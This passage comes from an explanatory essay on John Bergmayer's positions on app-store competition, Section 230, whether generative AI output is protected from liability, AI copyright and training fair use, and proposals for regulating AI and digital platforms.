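The Open App Markets Act is the closest match in Congress to Bergmayer's proposals. According to PolicySoup's *Open App Markets Act*, the bill covers companies that control both an operating system and an app store with more than 50 million monthly US users. It would stop them from requiring developers to use their payment system or punishing developers who offer better terms elsewhere, and it would allow other app stores on phones. The bill goes further on payments than Bergmayer, who would have let stores keep requiring their own payment system for ordinary app features. It also uses the kind of fixed threshold he doubted in 2018. It leaves out archiving, account transfers and free trials.

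When senators reintroduced the bill in June 2025, Public Knowledge said it was "in line with" the recommendations in *Tending the Garden*. This does not show that the paper influenced the bill. The praise quoted in the statement came from Bergmayer's colleague Elise Phillips.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an earlier version 20–2 in 2022, but it never reached the floor, reportedly largely because of lobbying by Apple and Google, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Bill Attacks Apple, Google App Store Dominance*. The current version was still in committee in June 2026 and will expire unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. More than twenty conservative and free-market groups have urged lawmakers to reject a similar House bill, the App Store Freedom Act, according to Sheehan (2026) in *Citizen Outreach Joins Coalition Fighting Bill That Would Weaken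 Phone Security*.

Courts have done more than Congress. Epic Games sued Apple in 2020 after Apple removed its game Fortnite from the App Store. In 2021 a judge ruled that Apple had to let developers direct customers to cheaper ways to pay, much as Bergmayer had recommended the year before. Apple then charged a 27 percent commission on purchases made through outside links, and the courts found that it had willfully defied the order (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). In August 2026 Apple proposed a 15 percent commission instead, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*.

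Bergmayer had warned that private antitrust suits might bring relief to only one company. The order against Apple helps developers generally, so the litigation has gone better than he expected on this point. In a separate case, a jury found in 2023 that Google illegally monopolized the distribution of Android apps, and in 2025 an appeals court upheld an order requiring Google to open up its store.

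The European Union has come closest to Bergmayer's sideloading proposal. Since 2024, its Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Users there can sideload apps from recognized developers, but Apple still checks and signs every app, rather than the independent signing authorities he wanted.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal, but its *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) limits the case to whether a court can punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the company's conduct. The US Solicitor General has sided with Apple on that standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026). Levytam (2026) reported in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* that 32 states, Washington, DC, Spotify and Microsoft support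 Epic. The Court will hear arguments on January 11, 2027. Its decision could free Apple from the contempt finding but will not settle whether iPhones should allow sideloading.

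## Section 230, copyright and generative AI

Bergmayer had spent years asking for tighter rules on large platforms, but he sided with Google when the Supreme Court first took up Section 230. ISIS gunmen had murdered Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google, which owns YouTube, because YouTube had recommended ISIS videos to users who seemed likely to be interested in them. They argued that Section 230 did not cover recommendations, because the company itself made them.

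### Recommending other people's videos

In *Brief of Public Knowledge as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent*, Bergmayer, Petros and Feld (2023) replied that recommending a video is a way of publishing it. In defamation law, publishing means communicating material to at least one person besides its target. YouTube puts a recommended video in front of viewers, ready to play, unlike a critic who praises a film without publishing it.

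They also saw no distinction between recommending material and organizing it. A website might label a list "Today's Most Important Posts," or choose the posts separately for each reader. A search engine ranks pages by predicting what the user wants. If companies lost protection for choices like these, Section 230 would cover little more than file storage.

The protection they defended had limits. A site is liable for descriptions it writes of the videos it recommends. An online marketplace may be liable as the seller of a defective product, and governments can restrict the personal data a company collects to target its recommendations. The three lawyers accepted that YouTube had promoted terrorist material in violation of its own rules. They wanted Congress to deal with such problems, partly by giving users of dominant platforms due process rights, as Bergmayer had proposed in 2018.

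The brief does not show who wrote which part. Alex Petros and Harold Feld were Bergmayer's colleagues, and Feld was counsel of record, the lawyer formally responsible for the filing. The brief cites Bergmayer's 2021 article *Section 230 Protects Speech, Not Business Models* and makes the argument in its title, so that part is probably his. The brief includes a required declaration that nobody contributed money to its preparation. The declaration does not cover general donations to Public Knowledge, such as Google's.

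Bergmayer explained his own reasoning more clearly in written answers to Ben Lennett of Tech Policy Press, a website on technology and democracy, before the oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*. In the answers, which Lennett (2023) published in full, Bergmayer called it "disingenuous" to separate the recommendation from the video, because nobody would have a claim if the video were harmless. He thought companies should perhaps face more liability for videos they make money from, but said this would require a new statute.

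In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the most important Section 230 precedent, a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its immunity even after someone tells it about a libel. Bergmayer agreed with the decision but doubted that the opposite result would have endangered the internet, since courts would probably have "come to a reasonable place." He therefore seems to have objected less to a narrower Section 230 than to courts narrowing it after 25 years. In a statement that Public Knowledge released with the brief, he warned that hundreds of trial judges would expand any loophole the Supreme Court created. He said that YouTube could probably afford to adapt but that smaller platforms could not.

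On May 18, 2023, the Supreme Court declined to rule on Section 230. In a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, it had just decided that similar claims failed under antiterrorism law, so little remained of the Gonzalez family's case. The justices neither accepted nor rejected Public Knowledge's argument.

Bergmayer had told Lennett that every appeals court to consider the issue had agreed with him. That stopped being true in August 2024, when the Third Circuit allowed part of a lawsuit against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl to proceed. TikTok had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge," in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 did not protect them.

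### Text that a model writes

The *Gonzalez* brief does not mention chatbots, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT seven weeks earlier, but its reasoning suggests how Section 230 might apply to them. The law protects a company that publishes information provided by "another information content provider," a term that covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A search engine that links to a libelous blog post is passing on somebody else's words. If the search company's AI model uses several pages to generate a new, false sentence about someone, the company has at least helped create the libel. There may be no other author to sue, because the model could have made up the claim or mixed up details about two people.

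Two examples in the brief closely resemble AI summaries of search results. One is a lawsuit against Thomson Reuters, which sold dossiers on millions of people. A court found that the company had created the dossiers itself, although the facts in them came from others. The other is a YouTuber who repeats a defamatory claim in his own words and cannot escape liability by pointing to whoever made it first. Bergmayer and colleagues concluded that Section 230 does not let companies "repackage data, facts, and claims from third parties" as their own expression. Applying this rule to AI is an inference from the brief, not a position its signers took there.

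During oral argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond selecting or digesting content and are "not protected," according to GZERO Media. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agreed in Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots*. He said the law assumes that whoever creates content is liable for it, and that a chatbot that makes things up is creating content.

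Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued the opposite in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She relied partly on a 2008 appeals court decision about Roommates.com, a site that matched people looking for housing. The site lost its immunity for drop-down menus that made users state characteristics such as their sex, but kept it for an open-ended comment box. By analogy, a chatbot could count as a neutral tool that responds to whatever the user types.

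This argument is strongest when the user supplies the harmful material, for example by asking a chatbot to polish a false accusation against a neighbor. It is much weaker when someone asks an innocent question and gets a libelous reply, because the comment box on Roommates.com, unlike a chatbot, did not write anything. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) describes a gray area between harmful content that comes from the user, which Section 230 covers, and content to which the company materially contributed, which it does not. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, similarly concludes that X has a better case when its chatbot Grok points to outside reporting than when Grok writes an answer that users are supposed to rely on.

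### His comment on AI search

Bergmayer's clearest public comment on liability for AI answers dates from May 2024, when Google was expanding its AI summaries of search results. *Section 230*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, reports his view that such answers could ruin publishers and creators who depend on visitors from search engines. He thought this would eventually hurt AI companies too, since their models need credible information. He therefore thought liability could be beneficial if it encouraged search engines to keep sending people to other websites.

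He was describing a possible benefit of liability, not explaining when the law imposes it, and a short press comment is not enough to reconstruct a full theory. The benefit is also indirect, because liability for false statements makes only inaccurate summaries more expensive, and publishers lose readers to accurate ones too. If Google eliminated the errors, it could keep all the readers without paying damages.

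Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, worried more about software developers than about publishers. He told the same reporters that uncertainty would grow as companies put AI into more consumer products, and that frivolous lawsuits would hurt small companies and open-source developers most. Bergmayer had made nearly the same argument for small platforms in *Gonzalez*. Liability is easier to justify for AI developers because they choose how to build and test their models, while a small platform cannot read everything its users post. Small developers would still have to pay to defend themselves against frivolous lawsuits.

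Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* criticizes a 2023 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to deny AI companies Section 230 protection. Its main objection is also the cost of lawsuits. Immunity lets Google get a lawsuit over a search summary dismissed early, while without it Google might still win, but only after a longer and more expensive argument. In Georgia, radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds, which shows that a company can win without immunity, but the lawsuit took almost two years.

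Neither American courts nor Congress has settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI. No court had explicitly extended the law to defamation by a chatbot when Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* appeared in February 2026. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote in April 2026 that judges in early generative AI cases were looking at how companies designed and operated their systems. In Congress, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill never passed. After a Senate hearing on Section 230's thirtieth anniversary, Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, described the wider debate over the law as "endlessly stuck in the mud".

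A German court has gone further and held Google liable for its AI summaries. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) welcomes the pressure this puts on the company to reduce errors, and cites the case of Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler whom a Google summary falsely identified as a sex offender. The article estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 percent and 5 trillion searches a year. The true number is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of that number would leave many people in MacIsaac's position.

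### Remarks to the Copyright Office

Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property law, so AI companies could not rely on it in copyright disputes whatever the Supreme Court decided in *Gonzalez*. On May 17, 2023, the day before the ruling, Bergmayer spoke at a US Copyright Office session on AI and audiovisual works. In his published opening remarks, Bergmayer (2023) expressed "personal support" for the striking Writers Guild of America and its demand that AI be a tool for writers, not a replacement for them.

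He said that using AI tools had changed his mind. He had expected "low-quality regurgitations and remixes" that would not deserve copyright protection unless a human had been involved in making the particular work. After seeing what more talented people made with the tools, he concluded that those artists deserved copyright in their work. He argued that the toolmakers did not own the rights, just as Adobe does not own what people make with Photoshop, and that a company could not use its terms of service to change who the legal author was. He also said that one user could not stop others from using a tool in a similar way, just as a photographer cannot stop another from photographing the same subject.

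The Copyright Office's January 2025 report on copyrightability partly supports Bergmayer's position. It allows copyright in human contributions to an AI-assisted work, such as creative editing or arrangement, but concludes that prompts alone generally do not give users enough control to make them authors of the result. The comparison with Photoshop is weak on this point, because a person drawing a face in Photoshop decides where the lines go, but a Midjourney user leaves most of that to the model. Bergmayer did say that rights would depend on the facts of each case, and he did not claim that every prompt creates an author.

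The comparison is also in tension with liability for AI text. Nobody would sue Adobe over a libelous image made in Photoshop, so if a chatbot were the same kind of tool, its maker should not be liable for a libel either. The two positions can still be reconciled because the laws apply different tests. Section 230 does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content, while copyright requires a human to have contributed original expression. A chatbot's answer can therefore expose its maker to a lawsuit without giving anyone a copyright.

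Bergmayer thought existing law could also decide whether an AI output infringes copyright. Courts already ask whether one work is substantially similar to another, meaning close enough to its protected expression to infringe it. He proposed that an AI output infringes if it is substantially similar to a work in the model's training data, and otherwise does not. That is a little too simple, because a similar work can still be lawful under fair use, which allows some uses without permission. He also did not say whether the user or the AI company would be responsible for an infringing output.

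He opposed letting anyone own a general style. He wanted the law to address convincing deepfakes without endangering parody, and to protect everyone's name, likeness and voice, not just those of celebrities. The Copyright Office took much the same position in a July 2024 report, recommending a federal law against unauthorized digital replicas that would cover all individuals and advising against protecting artistic style. Many other people had made similar arguments to the Office, so the agreement is not evidence that he influenced the report.

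### Training and fair use

Bergmayer's remarks did not directly address the biggest copyright dispute over generative AI, which has been about training rather than outputs. He warned against restricting "existing lawful uses of works" but did not say whether training was one of them.

Courts deciding whether a use is fair consider, among other things, whether it serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. The first US ruling on AI training concerned ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, to build a competing search tool. In February 2025 a judge held that this was not fair use, according to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. The Third Circuit agreed in September 2026 but distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, as the Rio Times reported in *Where US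 Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). ROSS lost because it had copied the summaries to build its tool. The tool returned court opinions, not the summaries, so Bergmayer's test for outputs would have found no infringement.

Two California judges ruled for AI companies on training in June 2025 but disagreed about market harm. In a case against Anthropic, William Alsup found training on books "exceedingly transformative," though he did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies. He compared authors' fear of competition from AI to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing the company had offered too little evidence, but he thought AI companies would often lose if their models flooded the market with competing books. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) concluded from three trial court decisions that fair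 use law was "not marching in a single direction."

Chhabria's idea, known as market dilution, is a serious challenge to relying on substantial similarity. Suppose a model produces a thousand romance novels in an author's style, none of them close to a particular book. None would infringe under Bergmayer's test, but under the dilution theory they could still make it unlawful to have trained the model on her books. She could then recover money partly because the model had learned to imitate her style, even though she would not own that style. The Copyright Office endorsed a version of this theory in its May 2025 draft report on training, while accepting that some training would be fair use. Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* criticizes the draft as rushed and wrong on the central legal question.

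The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI may produce a more important ruling. In September 2026, the Justice Department told the court in New York that Congress should decide how AI companies pay for training material, according to *The Justice Department Says Congress Should Decide AI Copyright. It’s Already Deciding* (Walter, 2026). Law360's *More Amicus Briefs Flood NYT, OpenAI Copyright Case* reports that actors, writers' groups, law professors and politicians have filed briefs on both sides.

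Public Knowledge has said more about AI training than Bergmayer has. Nicholas Garcia and Meredith Rose signed its written comments to the Copyright Office in October 2023. The organization also joined a September 2025 brief supporting ROSS. The Library Copyright Alliance, a group of library associations, lists that brief among its filings. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* warns that the fight between publishers and AI companies could make the internet more closed for everyone. Bergmayer raised a similar concern about search in 2024. As legal director, he may well have reviewed some of this work, but it is evidence of the organization's views rather than his.

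### A digital regulator

Bergmayer told the Copyright Office that many of the problems AI raised were not mainly about copyright. He said automatically generated junk was polluting the web, and he expected job losses to reach well beyond people with intellectual property to defend. He did not claim to have a perfect solution, but he wanted Congress to create an expert digital regulator that would make sure AI tools "ultimately serve the public" and could also handle older problems such as privacy and competition between platforms.

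The idea predates his interest in AI. Feld had proposed a regulator for digital platforms in 2019, and the *Gonzalez* brief cites that work. Bergmayer told Lennett that he hoped the brief would lead policymakers toward such an agency. In 2022, Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill to create one. He introduced it again the day after Bergmayer's remarks, but Congress did not pass it.

Three years later, Bergmayer opposed an attempt by an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to police AI. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, had proposed treating it as deceptive for an AI company to sacrifice accuracy to undisclosed ideological goals. The *Comments* (2026) from Public Knowledge, the advocacy group Fight for the Future and EFF urge the agency to withdraw the proposal. Bergmayer signed them with Garcia, Matt Lane of Fight for the Future and Archer Amon, a legal intern.

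The groups argued that accuracy has a clear meaning for an AI system that diagnoses disease, because someone can check its answers against known cases. A chatbot can get individual facts right or wrong, but no single correct standard exists for its behavior as a whole. After a model learns patterns from text, its developers train it further to answer questions and prefer some responses over others, which always involves human judgment. The groups considered those judgments protected speech, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print. They warned that a future FTC could use the same power to punish developers for their chatbots' answers about vaccines or climate change.

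They also argued that the FTC could not use a policy statement to override state AI laws, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions about jobs and housing. Bergmayer had argued much the same about the FCC's attempt to block state net neutrality laws.

The free speech argument weakens a developer's claim to Section 230 protection, because if a chatbot's output is the developer's own expression, the developer can hardly also claim that the words came from somebody else. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly about TikTok's recommendations. Bergmayer's position in *Gonzalez* avoids that result for recommendations because a user still supplies the underlying video, but the same defense is much weaker for text that a model writes.

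Bergmayer's opposition to the FTC's proposal is consistent with his support for a digital regulator. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accepted that the FTC could police AI companies' billing, marketing claims, security promises and use of data, and they encouraged it to promote competition. But the proposal showed how easily an agency with power over AI companies could try to influence their models' output. In his 2023 remarks, Bergmayer did not explain how Congress would prevent a new regulator from doing the same.
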